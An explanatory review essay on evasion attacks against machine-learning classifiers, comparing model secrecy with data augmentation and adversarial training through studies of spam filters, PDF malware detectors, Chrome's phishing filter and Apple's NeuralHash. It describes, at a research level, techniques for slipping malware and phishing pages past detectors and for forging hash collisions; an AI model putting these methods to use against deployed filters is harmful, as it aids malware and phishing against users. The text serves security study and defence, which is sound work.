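# Does keeping a machine-learning model secret protect it from attack, and how does secrecy compare with data augmentation?

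## What can be hidden, what can be trained, and how each is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as spam and legitimate email. In machine learning, a training algorithm fits the classifier's rules to labelled examples. Companies use classifiers to block malware, filter messages and spot forged pictures, so many people have a motive to fool them. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer, without changing the model or its training data. The classifier's operator can make this harder by hiding information about the model from attackers, or by training the model on altered data so that altered inputs fool it less often.

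Spam filters illustrate both options. Many give each word a weight, positive if it appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in legitimate mail, and block a message when its weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can bring the total below the threshold by appending enough negative-weight words, without changing the sales pitch. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. One, a naive Bayes filter, sets each word's weight independently, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The other, a maximum entropy filter, tunes all the weights together. Lowd and Meek then counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

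Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired, because so much spam already contained them that the filters treated them as signs of spam. A spammer with no access to the filter did better with words that were common in newswire articles or Usenet posts but rare in spam. It took 112 of these words to get spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get it past maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but had to send more than 60,000 test messages to find them. A search using 3,000 to 4,300 messages found lists of 59 and 20 words. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was easier to beat once the spammer could send test messages.

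The operator can withhold some of the feedback a spammer relies on. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) pointed out that test messages are useless to a spammer who gets no bounce notices, error codes or other feedback, though withholding these is little help if the spammer can open an account behind the same filter. Retraining also helped. The word lists had cut blocked spam by between 63% and nearly 100%, but after Lowd and Meek retrained the two filters on attack messages, both blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack. However, Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters only against the old word lists and did not search for new ones. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can search.

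### What a defender can hide

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A defender can also limit what the model returns to its users, or conceal that a defence is installed. These six kinds of information differ in how useful they are to an attacker.

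- The features are the properties of an input that the model uses. An attacker who knows them knows which changes can have any effect. Biggio and Roli give the case of a malware detector that watches programs as they run: adding code that never executes does nothing to it.
- Knowing the model type (a linear filter, say, or a neural network with a particular architecture) lets the attacker build a substitute of the same kind.
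- The parameters are the numbers that training has fitted, such as the word weights in the spam filter. With them the attacker can calculate which small change to an input raises the model's error fastest, and has no need to guess.
- The training data lets the attacker train a close copy. For naive Bayes, as Lowd and Meek note, the exact data and settings yield the exact weights.
- Output scores show whether a failed attempt was at least a step in the right direction. A bare label, "spam" or "not spam", shows nothing until the answer flips.
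- An attacker who knows that a defence exists, and how it works, can choose an attack that goes around it.

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to measure how much each kind of secrecy matters. They ran one evasion attack on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, withholding one kind of information at a time. With nothing withheld, 80% of attempts succeeded. Success fell to 10% or 20% when attackers had the wrong architecture, depending on which one, and to 18% when an attacker had only 70% of the training images. Hiding features reduced success the most, to between 3% and 7% when the attacker worked from images with the outer border cropped off. The attackers would not have noticed these failures, because their attacks seemed to succeed 67% to 99% of the time on their own substitute models.

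This was one attack on one small network, with 100 attempts per condition. Suciu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time without the target's training data, because the attacker had built a better training set for the substitute. So the protection they measured depends heavily on how much effort the attacker makes.

Hidden details also tend to leak. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a sequence of queries can expose a network's architecture, its training procedure and facts about its training data, and that attacks work better with this knowledge. The method trains many networks with known attributes, records how each responds to a set of queries, and trains a further model to predict the attributes from the responses. The many networks had to be trained on the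 same data as the target, which outsiders rarely have. *DREAM* (2024) allows them to be trained on other data with overlapping class labels.

Some facts about a model cannot be hidden. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" for an attacker who can only send queries, because anyone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

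### What the attacker holds

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters. Starting from an ordinary input, the attacker calculates which small change would raise the model's error most, makes that change, and repeats. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and says the main reason for studying such attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

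In a query attack, such as the spammer's test messages, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), sorts these attacks by how much information the model returns. If it returns a score for every class, the attacker can make small changes to the image, see how the scores change and estimate the direction that a white-box attacker would calculate. If it returns only a label, the attacker usually starts from an image that already gets the wanted wrong answer and moves it closer to the original while keeping that answer. Some services return scores for just the top few classes. The best attack that Suya and colleagues could assemble for that setting did worse than existing label-only attacks, even though the attacker had more information. They take this as a sign that the setting has been little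 studied, which is a reason not to treat a gap in the published attacks as protection.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target until the attacker submits the final input. The attacker prepares that input on a surrogate model, a substitute the attacker owns and can therefore attack white-box. The attack succeeds to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. The spammer with the newswire word counts did something close to this, since naive Bayes computes its weights in nearly the same way, by comparing word frequencies in ordinary text and in spam. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by using a few queries to improve the surrogate.

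Much of the literature calls both query and transfer attacks "black-box" attacks, and papers using the label differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Suciu and colleagues found one well-known paper whose black-box attacker knew the full set of features and another whose black-box attacker had only the raw data.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a key is public. Security engineers use "security through obscurity" as a disparaging term for relying instead on an attacker's ignorance of how the system works.

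Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it operates. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, which they think creates false confidence. They also object that outsiders cannot find and report flaws in a system they know nothing about.

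In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning. They say testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, and they see no justification for testing against attackers who are unaware of it. They allow the defender a small secret if it can be easily replaced after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for every input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can recover the vector by subtraction.

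A cryptographic key is short and random, so its owner can replace it in a moment, and watching a good cipher at work does not reveal it. A trained model is harder to replace and harder to keep secret. Replacing it means training again, and a second model trained on the same data is likely to share many of the first one's mistakes. Anyone who may use the model can observe its behaviour, and outsiders can often collect similar data and train a similar model without seeing the original. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, adds that an insider may leak the model, and that someone who owns a device with the model on it may extract it from the software. He concludes that the security gains from a secret design are "quite limited".

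Kerckhoffs's principle also fits machine learning imperfectly because it comes from cryptography, where designs can stay secure after publication. NIST contrasts modern cryptography, much of which rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, with widely used machine-learning algorithms, which have no comparable proofs and whose defences are mostly ones that seem to work in practice. Hall and colleagues add that if designers disclose the measure a model optimises, people can game that measure and make the model less useful. They know of no good parallel in security research. Kerckhoffs's principle gives sound advice about what will leak, but a defender who follows it and publishes everything may have no strong design to fall back on. Until stronger defences exist, whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much it helps in each case.

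### Two ways of training on altered data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images that have been cropped, flipped, blurred, mixed together or given added noise. Each copy keeps its original label, except that a mixed image gets a blend of the labels of the images it combines. The developer chooses the alterations without regard to the model's weaknesses. Augmentation is standard practice because it makes models more accurate on new, unaltered inputs.

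Adversarial training also alters the examples, but it searches for the alterations that cause the model's worst errors, and it repeats the search as the model changes. In effect, it runs an evasion attack throughout training and trains the model to give the right answers. A *hardened model* is any model trained or modified to resist evasion.

Let L(f(x), y) be the error of model f on an input x whose true class is y. Augmentation lowers the average of L(f(t(x)), y), where t is an alteration drawn at random. Adversarial training lowers the average of max L(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over every permitted alteration of x. The average over random alterations can be low while the maximum stays high if harmful alterations are rare, as they usually are. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, describes the inputs that adversarial training needs as ones that expose flaws in the model and are unlikely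 to occur naturally. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) compared several kinds of augmentation and found that a gain in ordinary accuracy does not always bring a gain under attack. Lowd and Meek's retraining falls between augmentation and adversarial training because its altered messages came from a single round of attack on the filter.

### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the usual rule limits the change to each pixel value, so ε = 8/255 means each value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such a rule makes little sense for spam or malicious programs, because the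 attacker needs the altered message to still sell something or the altered program to still run.

Accuracy measured at a single budget ε can mislead, because a model that leads on clean inputs may fall behind once the attacker can change more. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy as ε rises. Carlini and colleagues explain that finding the worst permitted change to an input is usually intractable, so a test measures accuracy against one particular attack, and a better attack can only lower the result.

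The benefit of secrecy is the model's accuracy under attack when the attacker lacks the hidden information, minus its accuracy when the attacker has it. The benefit of training is measured against the same attacker, as accuracy under attack with the special training minus accuracy without it. The figures below are invented for an image classifier whose owner can hide the parameters, use adversarial training, or do both. Every attack has the same ε.

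| Invented example: images classified correctly | No attack | Attacker lacks the parameters | Attacker has the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| Adversarial training | 88% | 75% | 50% |

Secrecy raises the ordinary model's accuracy under attack by 55 points, from 5% to 60%, and the hardened model's by 25 points, from 50% to 75%. Training raises accuracy under attack by 15 points when the parameters are secret and by 45 points when they are exposed, but it lowers clean accuracy by 7 points. Using both raises accuracy under attack from 5% to 75%, a gain of 70 points, which is less than the 100 points we would get by adding their separate gains of 55 and 45.

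Suppose the owner tests the hardened model only against attackers without the parameters, gets 75%, and compares that with a published figure of 5% for ordinary models under white-box attack. This comparison overstates the gain from training, which accounts for only 15 or 45 points of the 70-point difference, depending on the attacker, while secrecy accounts for the rest.

For secrecy, keeping the attack the same takes more care, because an attacker without the parameters has to use a different method. The goal, budget and effort should stay fixed, and each attacker should use the best method available. If the 60% in the table came from a careless transfer attack, and a better surrogate would lower it to 30%, the measured benefit of secrecy for the ordinary model would drop from 55 points to 25 even though the model hadn't changed. The stopping rule also matters. Transfer attacks are normally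 compared after an equal number of steps, but Suya and colleagues found that some do noticeably better when the limit is running time instead.

The white-box figure can also be wrong. Some defences distort the error calculations that a white-box attack follows, and Papernot shows a case in which changes prepared on a surrogate model fooled a hardened model more than changes calculated on the hardened model itself. An attacker who has the parameters can still use a surrogate, so when the measured benefit of secrecy is negative, as it is here, the tester chose a poor white-box attack.

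## PDF malware detectors: hiding the features, the training data or the classifier

A PDF file can contain code as well as text, and criminals use that code to exploit flaws in the programs that open the file. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers used detectors of malicious PDFs to test how much an attacker gains from knowing a detector's features, its training data or its type of classifier. The two detectors that appear most often in this work, PDFrate and Hidost, date from 2012 and 2013, so the results do not show how well current products would resist attack.

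### How the detectors work and what an attacker can change

A PDF file is mostly a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. Near the end of the file, a cross-reference table lists where each object begins, and a short trailer points to the table. A program that displays the file reads the trailer first, then uses the table to find the objects.

A learned detector turns the file into a list of numbers, its features, and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled malicious and harmless files. PDFrate, an online service, used 202 features, including the number of characters in the author field, the number of JavaScript markers and the total number of pixels in the images. Its classifier was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The score was the share of trees that classified the file as malicious. According to *On Training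 Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), PDFrate reached 99% accuracy on Contagio, a public archive of malicious and harmless PDFs, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless files. Hidost used 6,087 features describing how a file's objects connect. Its classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with the widest margin it can find.

An attacker cannot delete whatever looks suspicious, because the malicious code has to stay and objects refer to one another, so deleting one often breaks the file. *PDF-Malware* (2021) notes that removal usually changes how the file behaves and probably how it looks. Adding objects is easy, because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document. Most counts can therefore rise a long way but not fall. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* points out that inserting pages from a harmless document can push PDFrate's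 page count to the largest whole number the software can store. Instead of a perturbation budget, some researchers limit the number of additions, and others only check that the altered file still behaves maliciously.

### A surrogate trained on 100 files

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) compared two attackers. Both knew the type of classifier and the features, which were counts of about 100 keywords that label the objects in a file. One attacker also had the trained parameters. The other had neither the parameters nor the training data, so it trained a surrogate on 100 similar files, a fifth of the number used to train the target. It labelled these files by submitting them to the target, but the true labels worked about as well because the target was nearly always right.

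The researchers took 500 malicious files from Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web, and trained each detector on half of them. They tested an SVM with a linear boundary, an SVM with a curved one and a small neural network, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files. The attack repeatedly added the keywords that would lower the detector's score fastest, up to a limit of 50, and could not remove any.

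An attacker who knew the parameters could get almost every malicious file past the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack mostly added the same keyword repeatedly, usually "/Linearized", which is common in harmless files. The classifier with the curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade. The attacker with the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than the one with the parameters, so hiding the parameters and the training data together clearly had little benefit, though Biggio and colleagues plot the rates as curves and don't give a figure for the gap. However, the attacker with the surrogate still knew the features and could collect files much like the target's own.

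The neural network seemed much harder to fool, but only because the attack suited it badly. Far from the boundary, the network's score hardly changes when a keyword is added, so an attack that follows the slope of the score has nothing to follow. The researchers therefore gave the attack a second goal, to make the file resemble known harmless files. It then looks for the x that minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

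Here x is the altered file's list of features, g(x) is the score from the target or the surrogate, and x₁ to xₙ are harmless files. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets how much resemblance to the harmless files counts. Setting λ to zero gives the original attack. With λ at 500, both attackers did far better against the neural network but worse against the linear SVM, where moving toward the harmless files used up some of the additions they could make. *PDF-Malware* later reported more than 98% success for a white-box attack on a neural network trained on Contagio files.

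### PDFrate with one item hidden at a time

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov applied the method to a working service. They divided what an attacker might know into the features, the training data and the classifier. Each can be known or unknown, which gives eight combinations. They tested the four in which the attacker knows the features, because they knew of no way to attack without knowing them.

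The attacker's knowledge of the features was still incomplete, because PDFrate's designers had documented only 135 of the 202. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those 135 by following the technical report and comparing their results with the file details that PDFrate displayed for test files. Their software could alter 68 of them. It could increase or decrease 35 and only increase the other 33.

The attack exploited a difference between PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers. A reader jumps from the trailer to the cross-reference table and ignores anything in between, whereas PDFrate scanned all the raw bytes. Typing "obj obj" in the gap therefore raised its count of objects by two. Added text could also lower some feature values. PDFrate tended to use the last author field it found, so adding a short author name hid a long one. The attack turned one 2.7-kilobyte malicious file into a 27-kilobyte file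 that appeared to have 29 more pages and 86 fonts. It was also meant to remove the file's three JavaScript markers, but all three remained. An online analysis service confirmed that every altered file in the experiment still worked as malware.

The researchers used two attacks. The mimicry attack copies as many features as possible from a harmless file. It tries 30 harmless files for each malicious one and submits the version that does best against a local model. The gradient attack is the one Biggio and colleagues used, including the term for resemblance. It needs a score that changes smoothly, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers ran it only with SVM surrogates. Both attacks started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training, all but three of which scored 100%.

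| What the attacker knows | Surrogate used by the attacker | Median PDFrate score after mimicry | Median PDFrate score after gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | SVM trained on similar files | 42% | 34% |
| Features and classifier | Random forest trained on similar files | 37% | Not run |
| Features and training data | SVM trained on PDFrate's own data | Between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| Features, training data and classifier | Random forest trained on PDFrate's own data | 28% | Not run |

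PDFrate's designers set no official threshold for classifying a file as malicious. With a threshold of 50%, the better attack would have gotten at least three-quarters of the malicious files past the detector in every row of the table, even when the attacker knew only the features. Hiding both the training data and the classifier raised the median score under attack by just 6 points, from 28% to 34%.

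The training data mattered more than the classifier. Having the data lowered the median score from 37% to 28% for a mimicry attacker who already knew the classifier, and from 34% to 29% for a gradient attacker who did not. Knowing the classifier lowered the mimicry attacker's median score from 42% to 37%, but the same attacker could have reached 34% without that knowledge by running the gradient attack on an SVM.

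Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features helped the attacker most. Their evidence is indirect, because they never withheld the features altogether. They inferred this conclusion from how far the scores fell when the attacker knew little else. Suciu and colleagues did withhold features in an experiment on handwritten digits, and their results support this too. However, 67 of PDFrate's features were secret, and this did not protect it from attack.

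Attacks still worked when they were prepared on an inaccurate surrogate, an SVM that was trained on the attacker's own collection and classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. But without PDFrate's training data, the attacker could not reliably predict PDFrate's scores. A local random forest trained on similar files gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When the local forest was trained on PDFrate's own data, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

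For detectors that rely on hand-picked features, Šrndić and Laskov see no alternative to hiding enough of those features. They would prefer features taken from the malicious code itself, such as short byte sequences, because these are harder to fake.

### Training on an expected attack

Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, had also proposed a defence that changes the training data. They expected attackers to disguise a malicious file by setting its most informative features to random values typical of harmless files. They altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way and found that the retrained detector resisted the attack.

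Šrndić and Laskov repeated this on their own copy of the detector and got the same result. Their mimicry attack then reduced the retrained detector's accuracy to below 10%. Training on mimicry examples restored the resistance to mimicry. Training therefore helped a lot when the defender guessed the attack correctly and hardly at all otherwise, and the researchers consider a correct guess unrealistic in practice. Like Lowd and Meek's retraining of spam filters, this was not full adversarial training, because the altered examples came from a fixed procedure.

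### An attacker who sees only accept or reject

PDFrate showed its users a percentage rather than a verdict. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, considered an attacker who sees only the verdict, for example by emailing files to their own account and checking which ones the provider blocks. This attacker does not know the features, the training data or the type of classifier.

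The attacker needs a tool that randomly inserts, deletes or replaces objects in a PDF, taking new material from ten harmless files. The attacker also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer that opens the edited file and records whether it still behaves like malware. The attacker can risk deleting objects because the sandbox shows when an edit has broken the file.

Random edits to a malicious file eventually break its malicious code and also make the detector accept it. The attacker wants the detector to accept the file before the code breaks. For one file that Dang and colleagues examined, the code broke after 42 edits, but Hidost accepted the file only after 60. The difference, 42 − 60 = −18, is the score for that sequence of edits, and a positive score means that the attack has succeeded. The attacker therefore gets a graded measure of progress from two yes-or-no answers.

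The search tries 20 random sequences of edits and keeps the five with the highest scores. For each of these, it returns to the version of the file three-quarters of the way to the breaking point and starts new random sequences from there. To save queries, it finds the point where the verdict changes by repeatedly halving the range in which that point can lie, instead of submitting every version of the file.

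The search got all 500 malicious test files past both PDFrate and Hidost. Against PDFrate, it needed at most 494 queries for most files and up to 786 for the hardest. A simpler method, which tried new random sequences without building on the best ones, needed about 1,500 for most files. Against Hidost, the search needed as few as 427 queries and took an average of five minutes per file on ten computers, while the simpler method needed at least 1,131 queries.

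These results partly fill the gap that Šrndić and Laskov left. An attacker who can send several hundred queries does not need to know the features, so hiding them mainly protects against attackers who cannot test their files. However, the random edits suited these detectors, because both classify a file by its structure, which the edits rearrange.

Hiding the scores did not help either. Dang and colleagues compared their search with an earlier one that uses the detector's scores, allowing each 2,500 queries per file and making the detectors stricter. When PDFrate flagged every file scoring above 35%, instead of the usual 50%, the search without scores got 35% of the malicious files through and the search with scores got 26% through. Against a stricter Hidost, the figures were 62% and 50% respectively. The measured benefit of secrecy was therefore −9 and −12 points, which suggests that the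 search with scores was the weaker method. Dang and colleagues suspect that it did worse because it made less use of the sandbox.

The stricter threshold did much more for PDFrate than hiding the scores. It raised accuracy under attack from zero to 65% against attackers limited to 2,500 queries. It may also reduce accuracy on ordinary files only slightly, because PDFrate gives most of them a score close to 0% or 100%. Its designers had reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 20% and 80% made little difference to that accuracy.

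Operators can also watch for the attack itself, as Dang and colleagues suggest, since it involves hundreds of similar submissions. Query attacks on image models also involve many similar submissions. Monitoring does not work if attackers can copy the detector from their own device and query the copy in private.

### Random answers

The search by Dang and colleagues relies on the detector always giving the same verdict on the same file, so a defender could make the verdicts less consistent. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier proposals for doing this, such as giving the correct answer only 80% of the time, or switching at random between classifiers trained on different features. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý (2014) proposed varying the detector's threshold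 at random, and calculated that this forces a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks. *Randomized Prediction Games* (2016) models attack and defence as a game in which both sides choose at random, and includes PDF malware among its tests.

Dang and colleagues write that their results make random switching ineffective, but they never attacked a detector that switches. Later in the paper, they list random verdicts near the threshold as a possible defence that needs more study.

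Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out how much random switching can achieve. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a near-perfect copy. This is because the defender's classifier is one of the rules the learning method can find, so a perfect solution exists for an attacker using the same method.

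Switching randomly between classifiers makes the attacker's copy imperfect. Suppose the defender uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best copy then differs from the defender's output on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs, on average. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses each half the time, the copy differs 5% of the time. Two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often, because Δ is at most the sum of their error rates.

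The effect on attacks is just as modest. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker prepares one input to fool one of the two classifiers. The attack always works if the defender uses that classifier, and works with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. The defender's best policy is to pick each classifier half the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 1 − Δ/2. If Δ is 10%, the attack succeeds 95% of the time instead of 100%. Less accurate classifiers disagree more, which lowers the success rate further, but few defenders would want to give up accuracy for that protection.

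Vorobeychik and Li call an attack *indiscriminate* when the attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs. Against such an attack, the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier rather than switch. Their experiments with spam filters agree with the theory. Switching between two filters trained on separate halves of the features made them harder to copy, but this advantage faded as the filters got more training data and became more alike.

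Sethi and colleagues cite this work as showing that security through obscurity fails against "indiscriminate probing based attacks", which stretches the finding. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, "indiscriminate" refers to which inputs the attacker tampers with, not to probing. Both kinds of attacker have already seen enough of the detector's decisions to copy it as well as anyone can.

Sethi and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for the claim, although none of their data came from PDFs. They used phishing pages, mouse movements by people and bots, two pairs of handwritten digits and an artificial dataset. Their attacker probes the classifier, notes which inputs it accepts and generates more like them. Any accepted input counts as a success, which is an easier goal than getting a particular piece of malware past the classifier intact.

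The defender trained 50 linear SVMs, each on half of the features. The detector labelled a file "legitimate" with a probability equal to the share of SVMs that voted for that label, rather than following the majority. This cut the attack's success rate by 22.9% on average. The attacker then sent each probe five times and trusted only those that the detector accepted every time. This raised the success rate by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against a detector without random answers.

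Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep fresh random numbers secret. The attacker in this experiment never learned those numbers, but repeated probes were enough to find where the 50 SVMs agreed and plan an attack. Randomising mainly raised the number of probes needed, which may still matter to an operator who limits submissions.

### Features held in reserve

The other proposal from Sethi and colleagues is to train the deployed classifier on only some of the useful features and keep the rest back. An attacker who probes the classifier cannot learn the importance of features it does not use. In their tests, holding back a random half of the features lowered training accuracy by less than 5 points.

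Reserving some of the features did nothing to prevent evasion. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on all five datasets, about as often as against a classifier that used every feature. However, a second classifier trained on the reserved features accepted only 32% of the attack inputs on the two digit datasets, 47% on the phishing pages, 65% on the mouse movements and 67% on the artificial data. An operator could therefore use the second classifier to catch many of the attacks after they had evaded the first, or use the reserved features to retrain.

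Holding features in reserve also made the attacks easier to notice. Sethi and colleagues counted the successful attack inputs on which at most three-quarters of an ensemble trained on the original data agreed. Such inputs look legitimate in some features and wrong in others. On the phishing data, the share of these inputs rose from 19% when the deployed classifier used all the features to 56% when half were in reserve. On the mouse-movement data, it rose only from 0.2% to 7.5%.

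Sethi and colleagues argue that this does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know that the features exist and only their importance is secret. But their importance is still part of the design, and an insider could leak it. The defence also assumes that attackers learn what to change from the detector's answers. The mimicry attack on PDFrate copied every feature it could alter from a harmless file, whether or not the detector used it, so it would have copied many reserved features too.

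## Chrome's phishing filter and Apple's NeuralHash: models copied from users' devices

The attackers in the PDF experiments had to collect similar files or submit test files to the detector. But when a model runs on users' computers or phones, an attacker can copy it from their own device. They then have its parameters and can test as many inputs as they like without the operator noticing. Google and Apple have both shipped security models this way. Google tried to hide what its model looked for, while Apple said its model did not need to be secret.

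### Chrome's hashed features

A phishing page imitates a login page, such as a bank's, to steal passwords. In 2016, Google's Chrome browser, which had more than a billion users, checked each address against lists of known phishing and malware sites, then ran a classifier on unlisted pages. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) extracted this classifier from Chromium, the browser's development version.

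The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It had 2,130 scoring rules. The first was a constant, and each of the others combined one to four features of the page, such as a numeric web address, a link to a particular domain or a phrase of up to five words. If rule i has the weight Wᵢ, and Pᵢ is the product of its feature values, which lie between 0 and 1, then

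L = W₁ + Σ WᵢPᵢ

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Chrome treated a page as suspicious if it scored at least 0.5, which means that L was zero or more.

Anyone running the browser could read the weights from its memory, but Google concealed the features by storing a hash of each one, a number that the SHA-256 function calculates from the text. Nobody knows a practical way to turn such a number back into text, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the numbers match. Domain names and common phrases are much easier to guess than a long random password. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 features in about a day of computing. They could then read 84.8% of the rules in full and 9.2% in part, leaving 6% secret.

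They used these rules to disguise 100 recent phishing pages. Adding features with negative weights got all 100 past Chrome, and so did removing features with positive weights. On average, a page needed 3.7 added phrases, which the attacker could make invisible to visitors. Six added phrases lowered the score of an imitation Chase Bank login page from 0.9986 (L = 6.6) to 0.2784 (L = −1.0).

The rules that stayed secret did not help, because an attacker needs only a few features that work. PDFrate's 67 undocumented features had failed to protect it for much the same reason. Liang and colleagues did not test an attacker who lacked the recovered features, so we can't calculate how much secrecy helps. We know only that accuracy under attack fell to zero once the attacker knew most of the features.

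Liang and colleagues considered ways to make the features harder to recover. Longer phrases would defeat blind guessing, but useful phrases must appear on real pages, so an attacker can take guesses from existing text. Ordinary text collections in seven languages had already yielded about two-thirds of the phrases. Closing the source code or scrambling the program would make the analysis take more time and resources, but the classifier would still have to run on a machine the attacker controls. They concluded that protecting such classifiers was an open problem.

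Google has since added a neural network that examines an image of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) completely bypassed this network too, using altered pages that still looked convincing to visitors.

Google also had classifiers on its servers, where attackers could not copy them, but they did little to make up for the leak. In the 2016 design, Chrome sent a page's address to the servers only if the browser's classifier gave the page a score of at least 0.5. The servers could then run further checks before Chrome blocked the page, so they could correct a false alarm but could not catch a phishing page that scored below 0.5.

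### NeuralHash in August 2021

NeuralHash is a neural network that reduces an image to a 96-bit number called a hash. Unlike SHA-256, it is meant to give the same hash when someone resizes, crops or recompresses the image. Apple planned to use it to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos users were uploading to iCloud. Outsiders had a working copy of the network within two weeks of Apple announcing the plan.

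- **14 December 2020:** Apple released iOS 14.3, which already contained NeuralHash, according to The Register's *Apple didn't engage with the infosec world on CSAM scanning* (2021).
- **5 August 2021:** Apple announced the plan. The next day it was already denying that the feature weakened users' privacy, as Gurman (2021) reported in *Apple says new feature to find child abuse images doesn't create a backdoor*.
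- **17 or 18 August:** A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash. OSNews carried a report that dated it to the 17th, while MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) put it on the morning of the 18th.
- **Hours later:** Cory Cornelius, another developer, produced a *collision*, a pair of clearly different images with the same hash. Apple responded on the 18th.
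- **19 August:** Roboflow, a computer-vision company, reported two collisions between unaltered images in ImageNet, a large public collection of photos.

According to Vice's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*, Apple responded that this part of the system was not supposed to be secret. Apple said it had put the code in the operating system so that researchers could check what it did. It added that Ygvar had reconstructed a generic version, not the final one, and that further checks would follow any match.

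Apple (2021) described these checks in a security review published that month. The phone would compare each photo's hash with an encrypted database of hashes of known CSAM. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Apple would then test reduced copies of the matching photos with a second hash function, which it ran on its servers and kept secret. Human reviewers would look at those that still matched before Apple reported anyone.

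Apple chose the threshold to guard against accidental matches. It had found three false matches in 100 million photos, assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and calculated that fewer than one account in a trillion would reach 30 matches by accident. This calculation does not cover deliberate attacks, because someone who can forge one match can forge 30. Apple had to rely on the second hash and the reviewers to catch forgeries.

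The Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean* distinguishes two attacks that become possible once the function is known. In a forgery, the attacker makes an innocent image match the database and sends it to a victim to get them flagged. This also requires a hash from the database, which Apple kept secret, but anyone who has one of the listed images can calculate its hash. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a prohibited image until its hash no longer matches.

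Apple's further checks help only against forgery. As with Chrome's filter, the servers examine only what the device has flagged, so a prohibited image that evades NeuralHash never reaches the second hash. According to the blog post, secrecy is the main possible defence against evasion, but hiding NeuralHash would have undercut Apple's promise that researchers could inspect it. Evasion was easy in any case, because users could turn off iCloud Photos.

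### Attacks that need only a running copy

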